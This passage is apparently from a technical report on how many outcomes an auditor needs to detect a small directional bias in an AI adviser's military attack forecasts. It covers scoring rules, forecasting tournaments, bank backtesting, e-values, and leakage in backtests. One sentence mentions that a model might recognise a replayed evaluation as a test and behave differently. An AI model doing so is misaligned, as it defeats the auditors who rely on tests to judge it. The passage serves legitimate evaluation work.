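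Comparing scores also gives a factor of four. The AI's average penalty is 0.0009 lower than the other forecaster's if the AI's figure is right, and 0.0009 higher if the other forecaster's is right. Equal accuracy is halfway between these cases. The ratio of 2,500 to 720 is a little under four because the calibration test allows for the slightly larger variation in attacks that a true chance of 13% would produce.

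| Test | Average signal | Standard deviation in one week | Outcomes needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI's Brier score against a known target | 0.0009 | 0.222 | 376,000 |
| AI's Brier score minus a truthful forecaster's | 0.0009 | 0.018 | 2,500 |
| Stated probability minus outcome | 0.03 | 0.30 to 0.34 | 720 |

An auditor who wants to know whether the AI's probabilities are right should therefore test them directly. Comparing scores is suited to choosing between two forecasters.

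Real audits also have to compare the AI with an imperfect reference forecast, such as a market price or the median of a human panel. If the reference forecast is r, the expected difference in Brier score is (q − p)² − (r − p)². This difference is zero if the true chance is 10%, the AI's forecast is 13% and the reference is 7%, even though the AI overstates the danger and the reference understates it. The auditor could see the six-point disagreement before any outcome arrived, but could not tell from the scores which forecast was wrong, however many outcomes were collected.

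### The log score and rare events

The log score, written as a penalty, is −ln q if the event happens and −ln(1 − q) if it does not. Its expected value is −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q), which is also lowest when q equals p, so this rule is proper too. A forecaster that states q instead of p pays an expected extra penalty of

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

Statisticians call this quantity the Kullback–Leibler divergence and, with natural logarithms, measure it in nats. In the running example it is about 0.0043 nats.

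The divergence is the average rate at which evidence against the AI's figure builds up. Each week's difference in log score is the logarithm of the factor by which the outcome favours one figure over the other (1.03 for the true figure in a quiet week, 1.3 for the AI's after an attack), and the divergence is the average of these differences. At 0.0043 nats a week, evidence of 20 to 1 takes about 700 weeks on average. The e-value, a running measure of evidence that stays valid however often the auditor looks, is also calculated by multiplying such factors. The 700 weeks is close to the earlier figure of 720 because both calculations test the hypothesis that the AI's figure is right. An auditor who instead tests whether the two forecasters have equal log scores needs about 2,700 outcomes, much as with the Brier score.

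The two rules differ on rare events because the Brier penalty depends only on the difference between the two probabilities in percentage points, while the log penalty depends heavily on their ratio.

| True chance | Stated | Extra Brier penalty | Extra log penalty (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 13% | 0.0009 | 0.0043 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.00008 | 0.0141 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 0.00008 | 0.0067 |
| 1% | 0% | 0.0001 | Infinite |

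The Brier score penalises a forecaster eleven times less for understating a 1% chance of catastrophe tenfold than for the running example's bias, while the log score penalises it three times more. *The problem with the Brier score* argues that the Brier score can rank two forecasts of a yes-or-no event in the opposite order to common sense, and proposes a replacement. For example, if a danger has a true chance of 1%, a forecast of 0% has a better expected Brier score than a forecast of 3%, even though the 0% forecast denies the danger altogether.

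The log score gives a forecast of 0% an infinite penalty if the event happens. This strongly deters such forecasts, but a single careless one can make the average score infinite even after years of good forecasts, and the average is then useless for anything else.

Auditing forecasts of rare events takes many outcomes under either rule. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) simulated events with a 0.1% chance in each cell of a map, with between 2,000 and 20,000 cells, and measured how often different rules could rank one forecast above another. By the paired formula above, distinguishing a forecast of 0.2% from a truthful 0.1% with the Brier score takes about 25,000 cells, more than the largest simulation had. The paper recommends checking, before looking at the observations, whether the expected amount of data could separate the forecasts at all. *Regions of Reliability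 in the Evaluation of Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts* (2023) takes the same approach to forecasts of several quantities at once, and measures a scoring rule by its statistical power. A proper scoring rule guarantees that a truthful forecast has the best expected score, but the average score over a short record can be far from its expected value.

### Contests between two forecasters

Metaculus' *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World* used a simulation with known probabilities to test how many questions it takes to tell forecasters apart. It drew 1,000 events with chances spread evenly between 0 and 100%, gave one forecaster the exact chances, and added random noise to the log-odds for the others. It then compared their log scores with a paired test and repeated this 1,000 times. Even with 100 questions and what the article calls a fairly large difference in performance, the test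 reached significance less than half the time.

One of the noisy forecasters, which was off by 6.5 percentage points on average, beat the perfect forecaster in about 24% of 50-question contests. The paired formula gives almost the same win rate, and implies that an auditor would need about 600 questions to detect the difference between the two forecasters with 80% power.

These forecasters were noisy but not consistently biased in either direction, so calibration-in-the-large would not have detected a problem. A reader's comment below the article considers a biased forecaster who always says 55% when every event has a 45% chance. That forecaster still scores better than a truthful one 24% of the time over 51 events, and 8% of the time over 201. In the running example, the AI scores better than the truthful forecaster whenever 100 weeks contain 12 attacks or more, which happens about 30% of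 the time.

The more contestants a tournament has, the less reliably its winner is the best forecaster. Aldous simulated tournaments of 100 questions in which contestants' forecasts were randomly too high or too low by a fixed amount. In one-on-one contests, a perfect forecaster beat one with errors of 5 points 73% of the time and one with errors of 10 points 87% of the time. By the paired formula, a perfect forecaster would beat one with errors of 3 points about 64% of the time.

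Aldous then entered 300 contestants, with errors spread evenly from 0 to 30 points. The winner most often ranked around 100th in accuracy, and the most accurate contestant never won. The best forecasters all gave nearly the same probabilities, so they got nearly the same score. Among the many contestants with errors of around 10 points, a few happened to err towards the actual outcome on most questions, and one of those usually came first.

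The paradox weakened when even the best contestants had sizeable errors. When all contestants overestimated, the most accurate one had a relatively good chance of winning, because a year with fewer events than expected hurt everyone else's scores more. When half overestimated and half underestimated, some of the biased contestants won whenever events were unusually common or rare. Aldous concedes that the model is unrealistic in treating contestants' errors as independent, since people who read the same evidence tend to err in the same direction. Still, a ministry that tested 300 systems on 100 questions and bought the winner would have weak grounds for thinking it was the best one, and the winner might have a directional bias that happened to suit that year's events.

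Aldous also notes, citing earlier work on the game theory of tournaments, that a contestant that cares only about finishing first in such a contest does better by misreporting its probabilities, even under a proper scoring rule.

### Professionals against machines

Metaculus's FutureEval tournaments compare a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots. The organisers pick the bots by their results on other questions, so luck on the shared questions doesn't affect which bots are chosen. For a question that resolves "yes", the head-to-head score is 100 × ln(bot team's probability / professionals' probability). The average score is therefore 100 times the average difference in log scores, and a bot with the running example's bias would lose about 0.43 points per question to a truthful opponent.

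In spring 2026 the bots' average was −1.25 over 99 questions, with a 95% interval from −4.87 to 2.37. Metaculus warns against reading this result as a tie. The interval's width implies a standard deviation of about 18 points per question. Detecting a true gap of 1.25 points with 80% power would take 2.487² × (18.2/1.25)², or about 1,300 questions, thirteen times as many as the tournament had. A gap of 0.43 points would take about 11,000, far more than the 2,700 in the running example. The number is higher because the professionals and the bots disagree for many reasons besides a three-point lean, and every disagreement adds noise.

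The same kind of contest had produced a clear result a year earlier, in the second quarter of 2025. The bots averaged −20.03, and Metaculus reported a p-value of 0.00001. Scores varied much more from question to question in that contest, but detecting a gap that large would still have taken fewer than 30 questions, and there were 93.

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a gap of only 0.26 points in the professionals' favour, with a two-sided p-value of 0.935. That p-value implies a standard error of about 3.2 points, so the true gap could plausibly have been six points in either direction. The summer result was closer to zero than the spring one, but less precise. Establishing a true gap of 0.26 points at that level of noise would require roughly 900 times as many questions. The improvement since spring could also easily be due to chance (p = 0.784).

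A count of wins is not a proper score, though it can seem to give a firmer verdict. In the running example, a forecaster that always said 0% would beat the truthful one in nine weeks out of ten. In spring, the professionals outscored the bots on 64% of the questions, which would be a significant majority if each question were a coin toss, but the bots' wins were often larger.

### Testing hundreds of forecasters at once

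The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench and compares its entries with the median forecast of a group of superforecasters. In July 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported one-sided p-values of 0.41 for the leading system, built by Cassi AI, and between 0.14 and 0.16 for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. The data therefore cannot rule out equal accuracy, which is weaker than showing that accuracy is equal. The institute cautions that the intervals overlap substantially and that it last collected the human forecasts in 2024.

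About half of this benchmark's questions come from prediction markets and similar platforms, and forecasters see a market price recorded ten days before their forecasts are due. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) tested whether each of 527 entries had a better or worse Brier score than the market. After a correction that limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged entries to 5%, 442 entries were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better.

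Without the correction, two entries appeared to beat the market: Cassi's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecaster median (p = 0.017). Dominus estimates that about 90 entries might have had no true difference from the market, and about two of those would appear to beat it by chance, the same number that did. However, other people had singled out both entries weeks before the analysis, so Dominus argues that they should be treated as two planned tests. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on who chose the hypotheses and when, which can't be determined from the scores.

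An auditor faces the same difficulty with one AI that makes many kinds of forecast. Suppose a headquarters tests 20 kinds separately, each at the 5% level. If all the forecasts are calibrated and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Holding the overall false-alarm rate to 5% means testing each kind at 0.25%, which raises the number of outcomes needed in the running example from 720 to about 1,600 for each kind.

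If an AI copies a reference forecast, such as a market price, it also copies the reference's bias, and the difference between their scores is zero however large that bias is. In ForecastBench, 77 of 531 sets of forecasts had a correlation above 0.95 with the market price. Dominus stresses that this does not prove copying, since a good independent forecast would also resemble a good price.

### Generating more questions

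If scores need thousands of outcomes, one remedy is to generate the questions automatically. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) call forecasting "sample-hungry" because each question yields only one yes or no. In their system, AI agents with web access use news articles and company forecasts to draft questions about events in the following three months. Other agents then discard questions that are ambiguous, trivial or hard to check. In autumn 2025, the system turned 2,500 source texts into 14,073 draft questions and kept 1,499.

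About 350 of these concern international security, the Gaza war or Iran's nuclear programme. One is whether Poland or Romania would officially confirm a Russian drone or missile incursion before the end of the year. Such questions are much closer to a commander's concerns than questions about sport or share prices.

With 1,499 questions, Bosse and colleagues could distinguish Gemini 3 Pro, which had a Brier score of 0.134, from GPT-5, which had 0.149. A smaller difference was harder to establish. On 500 of the questions, having the forecasting system first break each question into smaller ones improved the score from 0.141 to 0.132. They call this improvement significant, but it appeared in only 94.4% of their resamples, just short of the 95% needed for significance at the one-sided 5% level. A three-point bias raises the Brier score by only a tenth as much.

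The scores also mix bias with skill. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, shows that every strictly proper score splits into terms for the uncertainty of the events, the calibration of the forecasts, and how informative the forecasts are. When Bosse and colleagues made this split, GPT-5 had a better Brier score than the smaller GPT-5 Mini (0.149 against 0.155) because its discrimination was better, although its calibration was slightly worse (an error of 0.018 against 0.015).

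The average signed error reveals the bias far more easily. The models' average forecasts were between 37% and 42%, but only 29% of the events happened, so every model overstated the chance of a "yes" by roughly 8 to 13 percentage points. With this many questions, the standard error of that gap is at most 1.3 points. Part of the bias may come from questions about whether a large institution would carry out an announced plan within three months, which almost always resolved "no".

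If the questions were independent, a test on the average signed error could detect a bias as small as about 2.4 percentage points across the full set for a model as accurate as Gemini 3 Pro. On the 350 or so security questions alone, the smallest detectable bias would be about 5 points. A set two or three times as large would make it possible to detect a three-point bias on security questions, and machines can write the questions cheaply.

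Mistakes in recording the outcomes then become the obstacle. Bosse and colleagues had AI agents resolve the questions and a human expert check 100 of them. From the four errors the expert found, Bosse and colleagues estimate an error rate of 4.9%, with an interval from 1.6% to 9.8%. Two were questions the agents should have thrown out, and two were wrong answers, one in each direction. Errors that balance like this do little harm to a test for directional bias. But the agents had particular trouble establishing that an obscure event had not happened, or had happened without much publicity. For example, they failed to correctly resolve whether the US Treasury had added at least five Venezuela-related names to its sanctions list, because they relied on search results and did not check the list.

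If agents missed real events in this way on 3% of the questions, a perfectly calibrated AI would appear to exaggerate by three percentage points. A larger sample would only make the auditor more confident in the wrong conclusion. Careful human checking would be a slow but feasible remedy. It took an average of 13 minutes per question, so checking all 1,499 would take about 325 hours.

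## Backtesting on live forecasts and on past events

A backtest compares a forecasting system's stated probabilities with recorded outcomes. Regulators have required banks to backtest their risk models since the 1990s, and a bank gets a new outcome every trading day. Even so, almost half of the models that underestimate a risk by half pass a one-year test. An auditor of a military AI gets outcomes far more slowly. The auditor can update the evidence after every outcome and stop as soon as it is strong enough, which requires a different kind of test. Another option is to have the AI forecast past events, though it may already have information about their outcomes.

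### Bank risk models

Each day, a bank's model estimates value-at-risk, the loss that the bank should exceed on only 1% of days. Supervisors call a day with a bigger loss an exception. The model in effect forecasts a 1% chance of an exception every day, so the auditor only has to count the exceptions.

The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, part of the international standard for bank supervision, lets a bank use such a model only if the bank backtests it over the last 250 trading days. The number of exceptions puts the model in a green, amber or red zone, which helps determine how much capital the bank must hold. National regulators turn the standard into binding rules. *CA-9.6 Backtesting*, from one national rulebook, prescribes the same 250 days and 1%, along with three coloured zones.

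The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* gives the probabilities behind the zone boundaries:

| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Capital multiplier | Chance if the true rate is 1% | If it is 2% | If it is 3% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Green | 0 to 4 | 1.50 | 89.2% | 43.9% | 12.8% |
| Amber | 5 to 9 | 1.70 to 1.92 | 10.8% | 53.1% | 65.1% |
| Red | 10 or more | 2.00 | 0.03% | 3.0% | 22.1% |

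An accurate model averages 2.5 exceptions a year, and a model with twice the stated rate averages five. Chance can easily produce a difference that small, so the second model is still rated green about 44% of the time. An auditor would need at least 800 trading days, or more than three years, to detect a doubled rate with 80% power, according to the sample-size formula for the calibration test.

The economist Paul Kupiec proposed a formal test for such records in 1995. It compares how probable the record is at the stated rate q with how probable it is at the observed rate x/n, where x is the number of exceptions in n days:

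LR = 2 ln [ (x/n)ˣ (1 − x/n)ⁿ⁻ˣ / (qˣ (1 − q)ⁿ⁻ˣ) ]

This is 2n times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the observed and the stated rate. The auditor rejects the model if LR exceeds 3.84, which happens about 5% of the time when the model is right and the record is long. With 250 days and a stated rate of 1%, the auditor rejects a model that has seven or more exceptions, and also one that has none, which suggests that the model is too cautious. A model whose true exception rate is twice the stated rate passes about 76% of the time. The traffic-light rule catches more of these models because it allows more false alarms. About 10.8% of accurate models leave the green zone, whereas only 1.4% have the seven or more exceptions that lead to rejection under Kupiec's test.

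The Basel Committee acknowledged from the start, in its *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996), that no cut-off catches all the bad models without also flagging many good ones. It still preferred an imperfect rule to pure judgement, and it used three zones because a single threshold would either flag too many good models or miss too many bad ones. In the middle zone, the bank has to show that its model is sound, which it can do by explaining each exception or by running separate backtests on parts of its business. Under the current standard, a day also counts as an exception if the bank can't produce the forecast or the result, so a bank can't avoid an exception by losing the data.

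These rules would also suit an AI adviser. A supplier could have to explain the misses if its system's results for the year were doubtful, and a missing forecast could count against the system. But a headquarters that receives one forecast a week needs almost five years to collect 250 outcomes. The 1996 framework also assumes that each day's result is independent of the others, although it notes that a single sudden change in the markets can produce many exceptions.

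### Testing after every outcome

An auditor with few outcomes will want to check the record each time a new one arrives, but doing this with an ordinary test raises the false-alarm rate. Suppose the auditor in the running example, where the AI states 13% every week, repeats the exact 5% test weekly and raises the alarm the first time it rejects. If 13% is right, the chance of a false alarm within 100 weeks is about 14%, compared with 4.3% for a single test in week 100. The chance is higher because each weekly test can reject by luck, and later weeks can't cancel an alarm. If the audit never ends, a false alarm is eventually certain.

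Waiting until a date fixed in advance to test forecasts can hide a bias that changes direction. Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration*, describe a weather forecaster who plans to test a new model after a year but notices a strong bias after six months. An ordinary p-value calculated then is invalid, because the data influenced the decision to stop. If the forecaster waits and the bias reverses in the second half of the year, the opposing biases may cancel out, and the full record may show no bias.

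The statistician Abraham Wald published the classic solution in 1945. The auditor picks an alternative to the AI's 13%, here a true chance of 10%, and keeps a running product. Each quiet week multiplies it by 0.90/0.87, or 1.034, and each attack multiplies it by 0.10/0.13, or 0.77. For a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power, the auditor rejects the AI's figure when the product reaches 16 (0.80/0.05) and accepts it when the product falls to 0.21 (0.20/0.95).

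Wald's test takes about 450 weeks on average if the true chance is 10%, and about 300 if the AI is right, compared with 720 for the fixed-sample test. It is faster on average because it can stop early when the record happens to be clear. The auditor can't know in advance how long the test will take, and with bad luck it can take longer than 720 weeks.

### Betting against the forecaster

Wald's auditor stops at one boundary or the other, but a headquarters that keeps using an AI will want to keep watching it. E-values allow this. An e-value is a quantity that is never negative and whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true, so a large one is evidence against the hypothesis. The auditor can construct one by betting imaginary money against the AI:

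1. The auditor starts with a capital of 1 and chooses an alternative to the AI's 13%, here 10%.
2. Before each week's outcome, the auditor stakes the whole capital, 90% of it on a quiet week and 10% on an attack. The AI's own forecast sets the odds, so each unit staked on a quiet week returns 1/0.87 if the week is quiet, and each unit staked on an attack returns 1/0.13 if the attack comes.
3. A quiet week therefore multiplies the capital by 1.034, and an attack multiplies it by 0.77.
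4. The auditor stakes the new capital in the same way the following week. The capital at any moment is the e-value.
5. The auditor raises the alarm when the capital reaches 1/α, where α is the false-alarm rate. For a rate of 5%, that is 20.

If the AI's figure is right, the capital is multiplied on average by 0.87 × (0.90/0.87) + 0.13 × (0.10/0.13) = 1, so the game is fair. By Ville's inequality, the chance that capital starting at 1 ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, however long the audit lasts. If the chance were higher, an auditor who stopped playing at 20 would end with more than 1 on average, which is impossible in a fair game. The auditor may therefore check the capital every week, stop early or extend the audit without exceeding the 5% false-alarm rate.

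In the running example, one attack cancels the gains of about eight quiet weeks. With no attacks, the capital would reach 20 after 89 weeks. An auditor who staked everything on quiet weeks would get there in 22, which is also the minimum number of weeks the fixed-sample test needs to reject the AI's figure. But the first attack would then reduce the capital to zero and end the betting.

The same method works when the forecasts vary. For example, the auditor could always bet on a probability whose log-odds are 0.30 below the AI's, which turns 13% into 10%. The auditor must choose each bet before seeing the outcome. The 5% guarantee then holds even if the weeks differ, as long as each forecast was right given what was known when the AI made it.

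Overlapping forecasts need an adjustment. If the AI states every week the chance of an attack within four weeks, it makes three more forecasts before the first one resolves. Arnold and colleagues split the forecasts into four interleaved series, bet on each separately and average the results. To keep the 5% guarantee while checking the results every week, the auditor must raise the threshold from 20 to about 75. Each series also gets only a quarter of the outcomes, so detection takes much longer.

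### How long detection takes

If the true chance is 10% and the auditor bets on 10%, the logarithm of the capital grows each week by the divergence, 0.0043 nats, on average. The auditor raises the alarm when it reaches ln(1/α), so the expected number of outcomes is about

ln(1/α) / divergence = ln 20 / 0.00427 ≈ 700

At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the threshold is 100 and the expected number of outcomes needed is about 1,080. If the bias is half as large, with the AI stating 11.5%, the divergence is about a quarter as large and the auditor needs about 2,600 outcomes at a 5% false-alarm rate.

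The average wait of 700 outcomes is not directly comparable with the fixed-sample test's 720, because 720 is the number that gives 80% power and the waiting time varies a great deal. The capital reaches 20 within about 540 outcomes half the time, and within 720 about 65% of the time. Raising that to 80% takes about 1,000 outcomes, about 280 more than the fixed-sample test needs, because the sequential test allows the auditor to look at any time. The fixed-sample test is the better choice for an auditor who will certainly test only once.

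The auditor also has to bet on roughly the right alternative. The table shows what happens when the AI states 13%, the true chance is 10%, and the auditor bets on various figures.

| Probability the auditor bets on | Average weekly gain in log capital | Expected outcomes to reach 20 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12% | 0.0023 | 1,310 |
| 11.5% | 0.0031 | 960 |
| 10% | 0.0043 | 700 |
| 8% | 0.0017 | 1,720 |
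| 7% | −0.0019 | The capital shrinks |

An auditor who suspects twice the actual bias would do worse than one who suspects half of it. Betting on 7% brings a larger gain each quiet week, but attacks happen more often than that, and the losses from them outweigh the gains, so the auditor's capital shrinks even though the AI is biased.

One remedy is to split the capital among several alternatives, because the average of several e-values is also an e-value. If the auditor splits it equally among five figures, one of them 10%, the share on 10% has to grow a hundredfold to bring the total to 20 by itself, which takes about 1,080 outcomes on average. Arnold and colleagues instead estimate the alternative from past outcomes and update it as the record grows.

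An e-value of 20 can also leave bias unlikely. Suppose the auditor initially gives a 1% chance that the AI has this three-point bias and a 99% chance that it is calibrated, so the odds of bias are 1 to 99. An e-value of 20 from a bet on exactly this bias raises the odds to 20 to 99, a probability of about 17%. Raising the probability to 50% takes an e-value of 99, or about 1,075 outcomes on average, and raising it to 95% takes about 1,760 outcomes. If the auditor had good reason to start at 30%, an e-value of 20 would raise the probability to about 90%. The threshold of 20 limits false alarms, but the auditor still has to judge how likely the bias was to begin with.

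### E-values on weather forecasts

Arnold and colleagues tested e-values on forecasts that assign probabilities to a range of possible values for quantities such as temperature. If these forecasts are calibrated, the actual value falls in the lowest tenth of the predicted distribution 10% of the time, in the next tenth 10% of the time, and so on. If the forecasts are always too low, too many actual values fall in the upper tenths.

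They first ran 5,000 simulations for each kind of known error, with 360 forecasts in each simulation, and compared e-values with standard tests at the 5% level. Overall, the e-values had similar power to the standard tests if the auditor could stop as soon as one reached 20, but detected fewer errors if only the final value counted. The standard test for continuous forecasts was better at finding bias, while the e-values were better at finding forecasts that were too narrow or too wide. The one-sided standard test was also better at detecting whether outcomes were shifted in one particular direction. An auditor looking for directional bias therefore loses somewhat more power by monitoring continuously than the overall result suggests.

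They then examined real forecasts of temperature, wind gusts and rain for 22 German weather stations, with about 1,900 days of data for each. They used the first year to learn the typical shape of the errors and bet on the rest. On the island of Helgoland, the evidence against the one-day temperature forecasts grew in the first half of each year and stopped growing in the second, because the forecasts were biased only from January to June.

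At Schwerin, the e-value for one-day wind forecasts passed ten million at the end of 2011, then fell almost to zero by the end of the record in 2014. The forecasts were biased throughout, but the bias changed direction, so over the full record the biases from the two periods nearly cancelled and the forecasts looked close to calibrated. An auditor who waited until 2014 would have found little wrong, but could have validly rejected the forecasts years earlier by watching the e-value. Allen, Ziegel and Ginsbourger (2023), in *Assessing the calibration of multivariate probabilistic forecasts*, use the same approach to monitor wind forecasts across a map of Europe.

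The Schwerin result matters for AI systems because developers update them often, and an update can reverse a bias. A falling e-value shows only that recent outcomes no longer fit the auditor's bet, not that the forecasts have become accurate. The auditor should record the highest e-value reached and start a new bet after each update.

### Replaying past events

Every test needs hundreds of outcomes, but history contains many. An AI could forecast 720 past crises in an afternoon, given only the information available before each one. This works only if the AI doesn't already know what happened next. Forecasters call it leakage when the AI has this knowledge from its training data or a search tool.

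Leakage usually makes a forecaster look more accurate than it is. Its effect on a measured directional bias depends on which answers leak. Suppose the AI knows the outcomes of 30% of the questions, regardless of whether the event happened, and answers those correctly. A three-point bias on the rest then averages 2.1 points across all the questions. The known questions provide no information about the bias, so the auditor needs about 1,030 questions instead of 720 to detect it.

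One-sided leakage can make a calibrated AI look biased. Wars and attacks leave more traces in text than attacks that never came. Suppose a calibrated AI would forecast 10% for each of 100 events, and 10 of them happen. If it recalls a third of those 10 and forecasts 100% for them, its average forecast rises to 13%, as in the running example, although it has no tendency to exaggerate. An auditor who finds a three-point gap in a replay therefore has to rule out leakage before calling it bias.

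### Asking the model what it remembers

In *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025) developed a test for leakage through training data. They gave Meta's language model Llama 3.3 70B only a company's name, its stock symbol and a date, and asked whether the share price rose or fell that day. The model could answer "up", "down" or "unknown". Their recall score is the total probability the model gives to "up" and "down". Because the question contains no news, a high score must come from something in the training data.

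On 28 July 2020, for example, Kodak announced a $765 million government loan to make drug ingredients, and its shares rose by as much as 318% the next day. Given only the company's name, its ticker symbol and the date of that rise, the model put the probability of "up" at about 99.99%. A researcher who showed the model the original headline and asked for a forecast might therefore be measuring its memory of the outcome.

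The average recall score for 2020 was about 0.88. The model's training data end in December 2023, and none of the 7,806 questions about dates in 2024 had a score as high as 0.0001.

A model can remember an outcome without using it in a forecast, so Gao and colleagues also tested whether forecasts were more accurate where recall was higher. They had the model judge whether each of 91,357 headlines was good or bad news for a share, and compared its answers with the next day's returns. When the recall score was one standard deviation higher, the link between forecast and return was about a third stronger. The effect vanished for 2024, as expected if memory caused it. A second experiment, on companies' investment spending, gave a smaller effect of about 12%. The method detects contamination but doesn't measure how much of the accuracy comes from it.

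An auditor could adapt the test to military questions by giving the AI only a place and a date and asking whether an attack occurred there. If the measured bias differs between events with high and low recall scores, leakage is a likely cause. A low recall score is evidence against leakage but doesn't rule it out, since the AI may have learned the general course of a war but not what happened on a given day.

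Simpler precautions, such as removing names from the text or telling the model to ignore later knowledge, are less reliable. Gao and colleagues argue that these leave the memory in place, and they cite earlier experiments in which models recalled figures despite both measures. Using only events that happened after training ended removes this kind of leakage completely, but that period is short for a recent model, so the auditor again has few outcomes.

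### Leakage through search

Current AI forecasters also search the web, which opens a second route for leakage. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes the problem in a system built at the investment firm Bridgewater. A search service asked for information about a company's shares as of 21 July 2024 returned a price from July 2025, taken from a live display on a web page. A search about a chess player's ranking, with the same cut-off date, returned an encyclopedia article that covered a 2025 tournament. Filtering pages by publication date doesn't prevent this, because publishers keep updating old pages.

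To guard against leaks of later information, Alur and colleagues chose a base model whose training data ended before the events in question, and they blocked pages that often leaked, such as weather archives and share-price histories. They also had a second language model flag any search results that contained later information.

They then checked this judge by hand on 502 search records. It had correctly flagged 16 leaks, missed nine and wrongly flagged 65 clean records. About 98% of unflagged records were clean, but mainly because leaks were rare. The judge missed more than a third of the leaks. From these rates, they estimated that about 1.65% of all search results leaked.

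That percentage applies to single search results, and one forecast can draw on many. If a forecast used 20 results and each leaked independently, about 28% of forecasts would contain a leak. Leaks probably cluster on certain questions, so the true share is likely to be lower. However, when Alur and colleagues tried OpenAI's OSS-120b on their own set of 1,610 questions, they found that 17% of its searches leaked and that these searches affected 57% of the questions. The model's Brier score was better than the prediction market's (0.1076 against 0.1106), but they called this performance a "mirage" because of the leaks.

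For their main system, they measured how much leakage could have improved the score. Removing every flagged response changed the Brier score from 0.1159 to 0.1161. Replacing the forecast with 50% on every question with at least five flags changed it to 0.1166. They conclude that leakage had no material effect, which is reasonable for overall accuracy. But a three-point bias changes the Brier score by only 0.0009, close to the 0.0007 change in the second check. A leak too small to matter for the score could therefore still hide a directional bias or create the appearance of one. An auditor should repeat these checks on the average signed error.

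The most convincing check uses questions that nobody can answer yet. Alur and colleagues ran their system on open prediction markets for a week in August 2025. By 26 August, 64 of these markets had closed, and the system's Brier score on them was 0.1002, against 0.1111 for the market price. With only 64 outcomes, the difference was not statistically significant. A live test also avoids the risk that a model recognises a replay as a test and behaves differently.

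### Questions that resolve early

Scoring only the questions that have resolved so far introduces another error, because they include too many events that happened. Many forecasts are about whether something will happen by a certain date. The auditor can record a "yes" as soon as it happens, but must wait until the date has passed to record a "no".

Suppose an AI answers 1,000 questions, spread evenly over two years, about whether various outposts will be attacked within the following year. The true chance for each is 10%, and the AI states 13%. At the end of the second year, an auditor collects every question that has resolved. All 500 questions from the first year have resolved, with 50 attacks and 450 non-attacks. Of the 500 from the second year, about 25 have already resolved as "yes" and none can have resolved as "no". The auditor therefore counts about 75 attacks in 525 questions, or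 about 14%. The AI appears to understate the risk slightly, although it actually overstates it by three percentage points.

Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, demonstrated the effect with a simulated forecaster that knew the exact chance of each of 100,000 events. Its perfect forecasts always looked too low until the last scheduled date had passed. Real forecasts can look wrong for the same reason. In 2008, the US Geological Survey published earthquake probabilities for California for the next 30 years. In 2019, earthquakes of up to magnitude 7.1 struck an area where it had forecast less than a 10% chance of one above 6.7. That already counts against the forecast, but the areas that have had no such earthquake can't count in its favour until 2038.

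Lehmann then measured the effect on Metaculus, using all 2,018 yes-or-no questions that had resolved by August 2024, with about 435,000 forecasts. Only 35 of them, or 1.7%, had a scheduled date that was still in the future. One was whether the Taliban would capture the presidential palace in Kabul by September 2026, which they did in 2021. Including these 35 questions raised the frequency of events at a given forecast by 1.47 percentage points and visibly shifted the calibration curve. This increase is half the bias in the running example.

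The auditor can fix this by counting a question only once its scheduled date has passed, even if the answer has been known for years. Metaculus makes a similar correction in its public track record. In the outpost example, the auditor would keep the 500 questions from the first year and find the correct rate of 10%, but would have to leave out 25 attacks that happened. An auditor who uses e-values also has to settle the bets on the scheduled dates. Otherwise early attacks would count against an AI suspected of understating the danger, with no periods without attacks to balance them, and the 5% guarantee would fail.

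Lehmann prefers to avoid the problem by asking for separate forecasts for shorter periods. If the Geological Survey had given a probability for each year, anyone could have scored the forecasts for the years that had passed. An AI adviser can likewise state the chance of an attack in each of the next 52 weeks instead of a single figure for the year, and the auditor can score each forecast as its week ends.

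## How many outcomes military forecasting supplies

A headquarters that makes one forecast a week needs almost fourteen years to collect the 720 outcomes in the running example. Intelligence units can produce forecasts faster: one Canadian unit made 1,514 in just under seven years that researchers could later check. In principle, that is enough to detect a three-point bias across all the unit's forecasts, but the forecasts about a single kind of decision are far too few to detect a bias of that size. Many military forecasts also concern the same crisis, never resolve, or prompt action that changes the outcome.

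### A Canadian intelligence unit

In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) studied reports on the Middle East and Africa that 15 analysts wrote for the Canadian government between March 2005 and December 2011. In the internal versions, the analysts gave most of their forecasts a probability on a nine-point scale from 0 to 10 out of 10. One forecast gave a 1 in 10 chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months. Two outside experts later determined what had happened.

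The analysts' Brier score was 0.074, compared with 0.25 for someone who always says 50%. Their average stated probability was within 0.6 percentage points of the share of events that occurred, but they were clearly underconfident. The best-fitting correction multiplied the log-odds of each forecast by 2.2, which turns 25% into about 8% and 75% into about 92%. These errors cancel in the average, but among the unlikely wars alone they would look like a tendency to overstate the risk of war.

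The near-zero average also doesn't rule out a bias towards one policy, because errors that favour the same action can have opposite signs. To find such a bias, the auditor would have to reread all 1,514 forecasts and decide which action each error favours.

The square root of the Brier score, 0.272, is the typical size of a single error in this record. If the outcomes were independent, the smallest average bias detectable with 80% power in the full set would therefore be 2.487 × 0.272/√1,514, or about 1.7 points. If 60 of the forecasts concerned an enemy's decision to attack, the smallest bias detectable in those 60 would be about 9 points, or about 12 if they were all 10% risks that the analysts overstated.

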